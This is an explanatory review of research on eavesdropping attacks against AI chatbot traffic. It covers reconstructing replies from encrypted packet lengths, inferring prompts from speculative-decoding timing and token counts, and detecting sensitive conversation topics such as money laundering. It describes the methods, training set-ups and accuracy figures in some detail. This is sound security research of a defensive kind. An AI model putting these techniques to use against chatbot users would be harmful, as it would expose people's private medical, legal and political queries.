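A single word's length reveals almost nothing about which word it is. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first missing word is a four-letter noun and the second is a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences. In an article on Ben-Gurion University's website, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, compared the task to playing the television game *Wheel of Fortune* on a whole paragraph with no letters showing.

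A longer sequence makes reconstruction easier because every word has to fit its length and make sense with the words around it. Suppose a reply reads "You should see a doctor today. Chest pain can be serious." Suppose also that each word is one token, including any space before it, and each full stop is another.

| Lengths | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real sentence | You | should | see | a | doctor | today | . |
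| Also fits | You | should | see | a | lawyer | today | . |
| Also fits | The | museum | had | a | famous | clock | . |

Chatbots rarely begin a reply with a sentence like the one about the museum, so a model trained on chatbot replies will rank it low. The sentences about the doctor and the lawyer are harder to tell apart. The second sentence of the reply has the lengths 6, 5, 4, 3, 8 and 1, which fit both "Chest pain can be serious." and "Court fees can be massive." The model will choose chest pain if its first sentence contained "doctor" and court fees if it contained "lawyer". Using earlier sentences as context makes the reconstruction coherent, but it can also let an early mistake affect the rest of the reply.

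A rough calculation shows how much depends on predictable phrasing. Suppose k words would be plausible at each position, a wrong word has the right length with probability p, and the passage has n words. Ignoring the links between words, the expected number of passages that fit all the lengths is

(1 + (k − 1)p)ⁿ

Suppose p = ¼ and n = 20. With three plausible words per position, there are about 3.5 billion possible passages, which the eavesdropper can narrow to about 3,300 using the packet lengths. On average, two thirds of the words in the remaining passages are correct. With 30 plausible words per position, about two billion billion passages remain, and on average only an eighth of their words are correct.

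ChatGPT's replies in 2024 were often fairly predictable. Weiss and colleagues found that their model did well on stock disclaimers ("As an AI language model") and on set openings for recipes and travel advice. Numbered lists also helped, because their line breaks and numerals produce a recognisable pattern of lengths. Weiss and colleagues add that a refusal usually names what the user asked for, so reconstructing its predictable wording can reveal the request.

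### From packets to sentences

The eavesdropper must first find the reply among everything else on the connection. Weiss and colleagues filtered traffic by the server's known addresses and by protocol, which was QUIC for ChatGPT and TLS over TCP for Microsoft's Copilot. Each service's replies also began and ended in a recognisable way. ChatGPT's, for example, began with a 4,200-byte preamble and ended with a 71-byte jump in message size. Anyone could learn these patterns by using the service and decrypting their own traffic.

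The researchers next calculated the token lengths from the message sizes. The four services in the live tests sent the whole reply so far with every new token, so each message was longer than the last by the length of the new token. If three messages in a row measured 500, 505 and 513 bytes, the two new tokens had five and eight characters. The fixed overhead cancels out in the subtraction, so the eavesdropper doesn't need to know it. ChatGPT split messages above 1,172 bytes across several packets, which the researchers had to rejoin.

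The program then split the sequence into rough sentences at every token of length one. Such a token is almost always a punctuation mark, since even the word "a" normally includes a space and so has length two. The program merged any piece of fewer than ten tokens with the next.

The attack translated token lengths into text using T5, an existing language model built for tasks such as translation, with a new vocabulary item added for each token length. One copy learned to write the first segment from its lengths alone. A second copy wrote each later segment from its lengths and the guessed text of the segment before. Each copy produced several candidates, and the attack kept the one the model gave the highest probability.

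In the paper's opening example, a user asks whether a rash is contagious and the assistant replies, "I need more details about your rash." The token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1. The reconstruction has "some details" instead of "more details", and its next sentence is about what the rash feels like rather than what it looks like. Both wrong words are the same length as the originals, and the subject of the conversation is still clear.

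The training data came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers took the first reply from each of 570,000 general enquiries and set aside 10,000 replies for testing. Training the first model took about two days on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 graphics card, and training the second took about ten, so an eavesdropper with modest equipment could carry out the attack.

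### How much of the text came back

Weiss and colleagues scored each reconstruction by cosine similarity. A separate model converts the original and the reconstruction into vectors u and v, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the score is

φ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. To choose a threshold, the researchers showed 100 people 50 pairs of sentences and asked whether the reconstruction revealed the content or topic of the original. Most said yes when the score, φ, was above about 0.5, so the researchers counted any reconstruction that scored higher as a success.

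| Part of the reply | φ above 0.5 | φ above 0.9 | Every character right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.78% | 27.05% | 12.85% |
| Whole reply | 38.00% | 8.83% | 1.05% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack accurately reconstructed 27 per cent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. Both figures cover only the first segment of each response. The March 2024 preprint by Weiss and colleagues gave 29 and 55 per cent.

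The published examples show how close a reconstruction had to be to count as a success. The model reproduced word for word a sentence introducing the signs of depression in young adults. It turned a warning about alcohol and "liver function" into one about alcohol and "sleep patterns", which scored 0.66. It also changed a sentence on foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" into one on foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation", which scored 0.53 and still counted as a success. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about diet, but would have been wrong about why. A reconstruction that turned advice to team leaders into advice to film studios scored 0.44 and counted as a failure.

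Later work from the same laboratory suggests that a stricter test would lower the figures. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) studies a different adversary, a program on the user's own computer that monitors the processor's cache, but reconstructs the text with a similar pair of models. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each reconstruction means the same as the original. In one test, 38.40 per cent passed this check, while 52.12 per cent had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The check was also unreliable, passing a sentence in which "Cyanobacteria and fungi" had replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

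On real network traffic, the 2024 attack had to cope with missing and grouped tokens. These are the shares of first segments with φ above 0.5:

| Service | Without irregular grouping | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in the browser | 38.21% | 35.55% |
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53.01% | 50.28% |
| OpenAI's programming interface (API) | 17.69% | 17.69% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 40.87% | 30.15% |

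OpenAI's API always sent tokens in pairs, which explains most of its lower score. The Copilot result is surprising because the researchers had trained only on GPT-4's replies and could not recover the lengths of Copilot's first two tokens. The two assistants evidently wrote similarly.

The eavesdropper's success depended most on knowing that style. When Weiss and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, its success rate on first segments fell from 53 to 5 per cent. When they kept the original training but used prompts on subjects outside the training set, the rate fell to 28 per cent. The model could still get an unfamiliar subject right, and it exactly reproduced a sentence about the effect of Greece's economic crisis on small businesses in Athens.

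The researchers checked fifteen services for the leak and listed ten as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, and three as possibly vulnerable. Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not appear vulnerable. The researchers began warning the companies on 1 February 2024 and published in March. Cloudflare, which fixed its own service, reported seeing no malicious use of the weakness, only the researchers' tests.

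### Streaming after the fixes

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what those changes left exposed. They surveyed seven common ways of running a language-model application and judged that only one had a full defence.

| Arrangement | Protection | What an observer can still extract |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Batching and padding | Only the sizes of packets of several thousand bytes |
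| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | The length of each token |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | The number and combined length of the tokens |
| APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | About two tokens per packet | The combined length |
| Other companies' chatbots built on those APIs, or on a service that pads | Only between the two companies | The length of each token |
| APIs of self-hosted models that use speculative decoding | Groups of varying size | The number and combined length of the tokens |

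This leak is least obvious in chatbots that other companies build on a provider's model. A medical start-up may buy its model from a provider that batches or pads every message, which protects the connection between the provider and the start-up's server. The server then decrypts the reply and streams it to the patient over a second connection, usually one token at a time and unpadded, because common web frameworks don't support padding. An eavesdropper near the patient can therefore see the same fine-grained packet lengths as in 2024.

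A packet that groups several tokens still leaks a good deal of information. For example, one packet from DeepSeek's API measured 804 bytes. Each token came with 264 bytes of fixed data, so the packet held three tokens totaling 804 − (3 × 264) = 12 characters.

The survey may understate OpenAI's protection of its API traffic. Zhang and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that claimed to pad API traffic. According to the undated programmers' reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, OpenAI adds random characters to streamed messages by default, and customers can turn this off to save bandwidth.

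### How NetEcho matches traces to text

Weiss and colleagues trained their models for particular patterns of token grouping. NetEcho instead collects examples from the target application and looks for those that resemble the victim's trace.

1. The attacker uses the application as an ordinary customer, sends it thousands of prompts, and stores each conversation with its trace.
2. A classifier assigns the victim's trace to a topic. A retrieval model, trained to place a trace close to the text that produced it, then picks the most similar stored conversations.
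3. A language model on the attacker's machine reads these conversations as examples and writes a reply that fits the victim's trace. If the trace shows two tokens with 11 characters between them, the program heavily penalises pairs with any other total.
4. A reasoning model receives the retrieved prompts, ranked by similarity, along with the reconstructed reply, and proposes three versions of the victim's prompt.
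5. The attacker sends these to the application and records the new traces. Any that match the victim's trace better than the stored examples join the collection, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

The attacker keeps querying the service after capturing the victim's traffic, but is still a passive observer, because the service's answers don't depend on what the victim sent.

Zhang and colleagues tested six set-ups: DeepSeek's chatbot and API, OpenAI's GPT-4o API, a chatbot built on a GPT model, and a chatbot and an API that they ran themselves with the open model Qwen3-32B. They did not attack the fully defended chatbots in the first row of the table. The medical prompts came from DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records, and asked which disease on a given list best matched a patient's symptoms. The legal prompts came from LEDGAR, a collection of contract clauses. Each dataset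 covered ten topics, and the researchers attacked 100 victim conversations from each dataset in each set-up. Attacking all 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in fees and took about 150 hours of graphics-processor time, not counting the processing time for collecting examples from Qwen3.

### What NetEcho counts as recovery

Zhang and colleagues report that NetEcho recovered about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. This figure corresponds to the mean of three similarity scores, which compare characters, words and meaning, and is not a share of words or facts. Two texts on the same subject can score well without sharing any private detail, so the figure needs a baseline. The paper provides one in the scores of the stored conversations that NetEcho retrieved before it reconstructed anything. The published scores, averaged over the six set-ups, are as follows.

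| | Retrieved conversations | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical replies | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal replies | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

Overall, the look-alikes already average about 60 per cent, and the reconstruction raises this to 71 per cent. The medical prompts gained least because they all follow one template, so two patients' prompts can be nearly identical except for the symptoms, which are the private information.

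The success rate has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues count a conversation as recovered if the similarity, averaged over prompt and reply, reaches 50 per cent, and on average 95 per cent of conversations passed. The look-alikes' mean across the three scores is 69 per cent on the medical data and 52 per cent on the legal data, so a typical look-alike would pass without the attack reconstructing any text. The threshold comes from Weiss and colleagues, whose volunteers judged single sentences on everyday subjects. Nobody has shown that reaching it indicates a privacy breach when the texts compared are two contract clauses of the same type.

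The gain was much larger in some set-ups than in others. Character similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.85 for medical replies from the GPT-based chatbot, which exposed each token's length, so the attack did recover actual wording. It rose from 0.42 to 0.49 for legal replies from the GPT-4o API, which exposed only combined lengths, while similarity of meaning fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

NetEcho's attacker also has to know roughly what kind of conversation to expect. The victims' prompts came from the same datasets and used the same templates as the attacker's stored examples. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable for a specialised application, such as a diagnostic tool that a curious colleague also uses, because the application reveals the subject. It is a much bigger assumption for a general chatbot, where users might ask about anything.

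Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in part. They extended the legal test to 100 topics of very uneven frequency, using 80,000 examples that cost $1,000 to collect, and still counted 97.9 and 87.6 per cent of conversations as recovered in the two GPT-based set-ups. The victims least like any stored example averaged close to 50 per cent similarity. But these were contract clauses on topics that the attacker had sampled. When they combined the medical and legal data, they reported only a 0.5 per cent drop in topic classification accuracy and did not reconstruct any text.

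As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of either attack. Pouryousef and colleagues cite both in their September benchmark but test only whether an observer can classify traffic, so it remains unknown how well NetEcho would work on conversations its designers did not choose.

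## Inferring content from the speed of generation

An eavesdropper who cannot read token lengths can still measure how fast a reply arrives. A language model often takes a noticeable fraction of a second to generate each token, so differences in its speed can remain measurable over the internet. Timing attacks on ordinary software usually have to detect much smaller differences, on the order of microseconds. How much the speed reveals about the text depends largely on the techniques the provider uses to speed up the model.

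### Speed-ups that depend on the text

Some speed-ups help every input equally, so they do not make the time per token depend on what the text is about. Carlini and Nasr compared eleven techniques and placed quantization, distillation and FlashAttention in this group. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that the hardware can move and multiply them faster. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and FlashAttention arranges the computation to suit the hardware's memory.

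The other eight do less work where the text is easy to predict. A model needs less computation to predict what follows "1 + 2 =" than what follows "log(53.5) =", so a provider that uses the same amount for both wastes some of it. One of the eight, Mixture of Depths, skips layers of the network for tokens that don't need them. Most of the others guess several tokens ahead, then check them. The best known is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model guesses the tokens and the large target model checks them. It can double a large model's speed.

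### One round of speculative decoding

A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can check a sequence of proposed tokens in a single pass. That pass takes about as long as generating one token, so checking is fast.

Suppose the draft model needs 5 milliseconds per token, the target model needs 40 milliseconds per pass, and the reply so far is "Take".

1. The draft model proposes " two", " tablets", " with" and " food", which takes 20 milliseconds.
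2. The target model scores all four in one pass of 40 milliseconds. It accepts the first three and rejects " food".
3. The system rolls back to the rejected token and replaces it with the target model's own choice, " water".
4. The next round starts from "Take two tablets with water".

This round delivers four tokens in 60 milliseconds, while ordinary generation would take 160. If the target model had rejected " two", the round would have delivered one token in the same 60 milliseconds, which is slower than ordinary generation. If it had accepted all four guesses, it could have added a fifth token, because the same pass also produces the probabilities for the token after the last guess.

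Suppose the second round delivers only " and", and the third delivers five tokens. If the server sends each round's output in one record, with 100 bytes of overhead, it sends a record of 123 bytes, then one of 104, then another large one, and the observer can estimate the token counts from the sizes. If the server sends every token separately, it produces a burst of four records, a gap of about 60 milliseconds, a single record, another gap and a burst of five, and the observer can count the records. Either way, the observer gets the sequence 4, 1, 5 and can tell from it how well the small model predicted the large one's text at each point.

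Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Speculative Decoding* (2026), give a formula for the average gain, which comes from the paper that introduced the technique. If the draft model proposes k tokens per round, the target model accepts each with probability α, and a draft pass takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, then

expected speed-up = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))

In the example, k is 4 and c is 0.125, the ratio that Liu and colleagues measured for a model with 70 billion parameters and a much smaller draft model. Text arrives 2.7 times as fast as it would without the technique when the acceptance rate is 90 per cent, but only 1.1 times as fast when the rate is 40 per cent.

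In practice, acceptance rates vary with the text. Liu and colleagues found large differences between datasets, between requests in the same dataset, and between positions in the same reply. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speculative decoding, describes the technique's speed-ups as inherently dependent on the data. The speed-ups also depend on how busy the server is. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on school mathematics problems, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the number of requests handled together rose from 1 to 128. A reply's overall speed is therefore an unreliable guide to its content. Load should have much less effect on the number of tokens accepted in each round.

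### Telling prompts apart by arrival times

Carlini and Nasr first tested the leak on their own server. They ran open-source models behind an encrypted connection, placed a simulated victim on a separate cloud machine, and gave the eavesdropper only the packet arrival times. The victim asked the model either to list 50 random numbers or to count from 1 to 50. Replies stopped at 150 tokens, so their length could not identify the prompt. After training on 100 queries per prompt, the eavesdropper could almost always tell the two prompts apart with each of the five techniques tested for speeding up generation. These included speculative decoding, SpecInfer, which uses several small draft models, and Medusa, which adds extra prediction layers to the target model.

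This pair of prompts suits the attack unusually well because a draft model can continue 1, 2, 3 almost without error but can only guess at random numbers. In a harder test, the victim asked for either medical advice or programming help, and ChatGPT played the user's part to continue the conversation for eight rounds. A classifier trained on other conversations eventually picked the right topic between 89.5 and 99.8 per cent of the time, depending on the technique. The paper's summary describes this as over 90 per cent precision. The classifier had only two topics to choose from, and it was less accurate after a single reply.

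Carlini and Nasr had to infer from the outside whether commercial services used such techniques. They timed GPT-4 on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and on harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A preview release from around the start of 2024 was 10 per cent faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones. They then attacked several services.

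| Service in 2024 | What the observer had to identify | Evidence | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 API | Which of the two number prompts | Times | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus API | The same | Times | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus API | The same | Times and packet sizes | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Medical or programming question | Times and packet sizes | 79% and 82% | 50% |
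| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Which of ten languages | Times and packet sizes | 49% and 48% | 10% |

Claude's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which distorted the timings and made Claude seem fairly safe at first. Each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. Once they had corrected for the grouping, the attack made no errors.

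The website results are weaker than they look. The topic test used 40 questions, each repeated 20 times, so a classifier could score well by recognising individual questions rather than their topics, unless the test questions were absent from its training data. The simple statistical model that worked on the APIs also scored below 30 per cent on the website, so Carlini and Nasr replaced it with a small neural network.

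An observer who sends nothing during the attack could carry out all of these experiments, but may have to repeat the training queries from time to time. Over a month with the original training data, the attack on Claude stayed accurate, the attack on GPT-4 slowly became less accurate, and the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Providers have since replaced all these models, and the figures can't be assumed to apply to current ones.

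Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) later combined the two kinds of evidence more systematically. They used recorded packets to infer both the size of each token and whether the server had produced it through an optimisation such as speculative decoding. They predicted private attributes of users in medical and financial applications with 71 to 92 per cent accuracy on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and 50 to 90 per cent on ChatGPT.

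### Counting the accepted tokens

Arrival times are a noisy record of what happens in each round, and packet sizes can be a better one. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each round delivered. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore classes their attack as traffic analysis in which timing may play a part but is not the only channel.

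The victim is a patient who asks a medical chatbot one of 50 questions, such as "What causes Shingles?", and the eavesdropper knows the list. The eavesdropper sends each question to the chatbot up to 30 times, records the packet sizes, and uses them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The researchers then tested the classifier on five new runs of each question. Packet size correlates imperfectly with the number of tokens (0.75 in one sample), but the attack only needs the same question to produce a similar pattern each time. In a check on one scheme, traces of the same question had a similarity of 0.9 to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for traces of different questions.

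The four attacked schemes get their draft tokens from different sources. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

| Scheme | Source of the draft tokens | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | At temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Text retrieved from a datastore | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
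| EAGLE | The target model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

Random guessing would succeed 2 per cent of the time. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same question, so the trace repeats too, but at a high temperature both the wording and the trace vary. A high temperature hardly affects REST because its retrieved drafts produce very distinct and stable patterns.

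Wei and colleagues also found that the classifier did about as well or better when all 50 questions began "What are the symptoms of", so it wasn't relying on differences in how the questions were phrased. But when they trained it on the original questions and tested it on rephrased ones, accuracy reached only 40 per cent for REST, 20 per cent for BiLD and 19 per cent for LADE. The original success therefore came much more from recognising replies the eavesdropper had already seen than from recognising the disease.

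In a further test, the eavesdropper trained on a different list of 50 common diseases. Wei and colleagues counted a guess as correct if a language model judged that the guessed disease shared symptoms with the real one. The eavesdropper succeeded 23 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for random guesses from the same list. The lists overlapped, since both include the question about the symptoms of the common cold.

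The EAGLE figures come from a more realistic set-up, with a vLLM server in the cloud and a client more than 1,500 miles away. Wei and colleagues compared packet sizes with arrival times alone, the evidence Carlini and Nasr had mostly used. At temperature 0.3, an observer could identify 77.6 per cent of the questions from sizes and 14.4 per cent from times. Under a simulated heavy load on the server, the result for times fell to 6.4 per cent and the result for sizes stayed at 77.6 per cent. The simulation altered only the timings, so the comparison under load is less informative than it seems. Real load might also make it harder to tell which packets belong to the same round, which the observer judges by whether they arrive within 55 milliseconds of each other. The paper's conclusion and the 2026 survey both give an accuracy of over 90 per cent for vLLM servers, but the highest result in the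 remote test is 77.6 per cent.

The attack also works when the server pads every token to the same size, a defence against reconstructing text from token lengths, because a packet with four tokens is still four times as large as a packet with one. With this padding, accuracy at temperature 0.3 was still about 80 per cent for BiLD and 40 to 50 per cent for LADE. To hide the token counts as well, the server must pad whole packets to a constant length.

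A passive observer could carry out the fingerprinting attack if it has a good idea of what the victim might ask. Wei and colleagues' other main attack, which extracts text from REST's datastore, requires a malicious user to send queries.

### Multi-token prediction and reasoning models

Some newer models use multi-token prediction instead of a separate draft model. Developers train extra output layers together with the main model, and these layers propose the next few tokens. DeepSeek uses this technique in its public service. In the 2025 NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues found traces of it in traffic from both DeepSeek's chatbot and its API. The chatbot sent tokens in quick bursts of separate packets, while the API sent grouped tokens at steady intervals. An observer could recover the same sequence of token counts, such as 1, 3, 2, 1, from either.

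To see how much the counts alone reveal, the researchers trained a classifier without the character lengths to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| System | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B chatbot on vLLM, with speculative decoding | 77.7% | 64.9% |
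| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% |

The counts were useless for GPT-4o because 98 per cent of its packets held exactly two tokens. This conflicts with Soleimani and colleagues' earlier success against ChatGPT. NetEcho suggests that OpenAI had either used more low-level optimisations or deliberately rearranged its packets. Rearranging packets does not remove every leak. Accuracy on GPT-4o rose to 73 per cent for medical topics and 81 per cent for legal ones when the combined character lengths were used. All of these classifications use recorded traffic and need no queries during the attack.

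Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If the service streams those steps, an observer has more rounds to record. Liu and colleagues found that speculative decoding works well on such text. With EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, a reasoning model ran 1.64 to 1.80 times as fast on difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, the target model generally accepted longer runs of tokens as the reply went on. The study did not measure leakage, so it is unclear whether the longer traces make prompts easier to identify. If the service hides the reasoning, the observer sees a pause instead, and its length still depends on how much the model wrote.

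### From response time to token count

Total response time can leak information even if a service uses no speculative decoding and sends its reply all at once. If a model spends roughly the same time on every token, its response time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used this relationship to estimate the number of tokens in a reply, and from that to infer a private fact about the user. On models they ran on their own machine, the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987.

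The first target was machine translation. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, tends to produce smaller tokens for languages that were rare in its training data. Suppose two translations are each 240 bytes long, but one takes 60 tokens and the other 120. At 20 milliseconds per token, the first arrives after 1.2 seconds and the second after 2.4. The observer can measure the length and the time, and divide one by the other to estimate the number of bytes per token. The observer also compares the lengths of the input and output, because the same sentence takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

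Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie built a profile of each language from 1,000 translations. They gave the observer 50 requests from a user who always translated into the same language. With the client in Ohio and the server in Oregon, the observer's average precision in identifying that language was 83.2, 75.8 and 81.3 per cent on three translation models, with ten to twelve possible languages. The observer identified Chinese and Russian every time, but precision was only 52 per cent for Spanish on one model and 34 per cent for Portuguese on another, because the Romance languages resemble each other. Precision also rose with the number of requests. When the observer knew the exact token counts for one of the models, it was 48 per cent from a single request, 66 per cent from ten and 82.5 per cent from fifty.

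The second target was a model that sorts text into one of two classes and then explains its choice. Explanations for one class are often longer. For example, Google's Gemma 2 wrote more when it answered that two arguments were not similar than when it answered that they were. The observer uses 200 examples to learn a threshold for the number of tokens, adjusted for the length of the input, and guesses the class by whether a reply falls above or below it.

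The paper's summary reports a precision of over 70 per cent for this attack, but that figure relies on favourable examples in the prompt. Developers often include a few worked examples to show the model what they want. When the examples for both classes had explanations of equal length, precision on Gemma 2 averaged 63 to 67 per cent even with exact token counts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It rose to 79 per cent when the examples exaggerated the model's existing tendency to write longer explanations for one class. With favourable examples and response times instead of exact counts, precision was 76 per cent on Gemma 2 and 75 per cent on GPT-4o over the internet. A passive observer can't choose the examples, so this higher precision depends on the developer having written uneven ones.

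The open-source tests also assumed that the server handled one request at a time. On GPT-4o, the correlation between response time and token count was only 0.37. The time per token could more than double depending on the load on OpenAI's servers, and network delays varied by about 30 per cent. Speculative decoding may also have weakened the correlation, since it makes the time per token uneven. This unevenness can make the attack less accurate, but it also makes the attack of Wei and colleagues possible.

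An observer who sends nothing during the attack could identify the language of a translation and run the simpler versions of the classification attack. In the best version against GPT-4o, the observer also sends its own requests every minute while watching the victim, to measure how busy the service is, and corrects the victim's response time accordingly. The answers to these requests don't depend on what the victim wrote, but the provider could notice the account sending them. The extra requests made little difference when the load was steady. On one of the five days tested, they raised precision by six percentage points.

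## Recognising the topic of a conversation

To find people who ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject, an eavesdropper only has to distinguish conversations on that subject from other conversations. It doesn't need the users' exact words or a list of the questions they might ask. McDonald and Bar Or built Whisper Leak to test how well a passive observer could make this distinction. Their observer might be a government agency working through an internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network as the victim. In Microsoft's public account of the work, McDonald and Bar Or mention protests, banned material, elections and journalism as subjects that an oppressive government might search for.

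### One question asked a hundred ways

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as a stand-in for such a subject. A language model wrote 100 phrasings of the question, from "Is money laundering illegal?" to "Are there international laws against money laundering?" For the background, they took 11,716 unrelated questions at random from a public collection of Quora posts, such as where in the world the most rainbows occur.

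They sent each money-laundering phrasing 100 times and each unrelated question once, and collected up to 21,716 recordings for each of 28 models. They shuffled all the questions together so that a change in server load would affect both kinds. They also inserted extra spaces at random to make every prompt unique, because caching might have sped up replies to the repeated questions and made them identifiable. They set the temperature to 1.0, so the replies varied.

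For each trial they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings, with all their repetitions, and tested the classifier on those, so it had to recognise wordings that were not in its training data. Wei and colleagues' classifier had done very well on repeated questions but much worse on rephrased ones.

McDonald and Bar Or trained three kinds of classifier:

- LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. It treats the trace as a flat list of numbers.
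- An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, reads the trace in order and keeps a memory of what came earlier.
- The third adapts DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on text. It sorts the record sizes into 50 bins and the gaps between records into another 50, and treats each bin as a word, so that a trace becomes a kind of sentence.

They trained each classifier on sizes alone, on times alone and on both, which makes nine versions of the attack for every model.

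### What AUPRC measures

Each classifier gives a trace a score, and the attacker decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A strict threshold usually gives high precision and low recall, while a looser one catches more of the target conversations but raises more false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or summarised this trade-off across all thresholds with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 100 per cent for a perfect detector.

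Suppose a classifier ranks five traces, from most to least suspicious, as target, target, unrelated, target, unrelated. Precision is 100 per cent when the threshold is just low enough to include the first target, 100 per cent at the second and 75 per cent at the third. The average of these, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is 92 per cent. With the same classifier but ten times as many unrelated traces at the same scores, precision at the third target would fall to 3 in 13 and the average to 74 per cent.

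An AUPRC of 98 per cent applies only to the mixture of traces in the test, and it isn't the share of conversations that the attack classifies correctly. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of targets in that mixture, which McDonald and Bar Or give as 50 per cent.

The scores below are the best that any of the three classifiers achieved with each type of evidence, taking the median of five trials. The last column gives McDonald and Bar Or's estimate of how many tokens the service sent at a time.

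| Provider and model | Best overall | Sizes alone | Times alone | Tokens sent together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 1 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Turbo | 99.0% | 98.9% | 71.9% | 4.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 1 |
| Microsoft GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 1 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 17.7 |
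| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.6% | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% | 2.2 |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98 per cent, but their table shows 12 above that level, one at 98.0 per cent and four between 97.1 and 97.8 per cent. Six models scored between 71 and 84 per cent: three versions of Gemini, the two Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Choosing the best of nine attacks after seeing the test results also slightly inflates the scores. On Nova Pro, the other eight attacks scored from 46.2 to 74.9 per cent.

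Record sizes carried nearly all the information for the most exposed services. Timing mattered more for Gemini, which sent tokens in large groups. Grouping doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Alibaba's service grouped tokens and scored 99 per cent, while Nova Pro sent them one at a time and scored much lower. GPT-4o mini leaked more from OpenAI's servers than from Microsoft's, so the way a company delivers the text evidently matters as well as the model.

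McDonald and Bar Or varied the temperature of GPT-4o, which controls the randomness of its replies, from 0 to 1 on Microsoft's Azure service. The attack may have been slightly less successful at higher temperatures, but the decline was not statistically significant. The attack seems to depend on features that many differently worded answers to the same question share.

All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, and McDonald and Bar Or recorded their traffic before OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed fixes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the commercial models in use in December 2026. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, still cites the 28-model result. Newer evidence comes from other kinds of test. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues identified the topic of medical and legal conversations with about 90 per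 cent accuracy, but providers have since replaced the models they tested. In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found that traffic reveals broad categories of prompt, but they used small open-weight models on their own server.

### One conversation in ten thousand

McDonald and Bar Or projected how well the Whisper Leak attack would detect a rare topic, assuming that an observer watched 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the attack would identify a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with 100 per cent precision. For eight of these models, it would identify half with the same precision. In the public account, they describe this precision as "no false alarms".

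They did not record 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. They measured how often the classifier raised a false alarm in a much smaller test and calculated what would happen at the larger ratio. If R is the recall, f the share of unrelated conversations that trigger an alarm, and r the number of unrelated conversations for every target, then

precision = R / (R + r × f)

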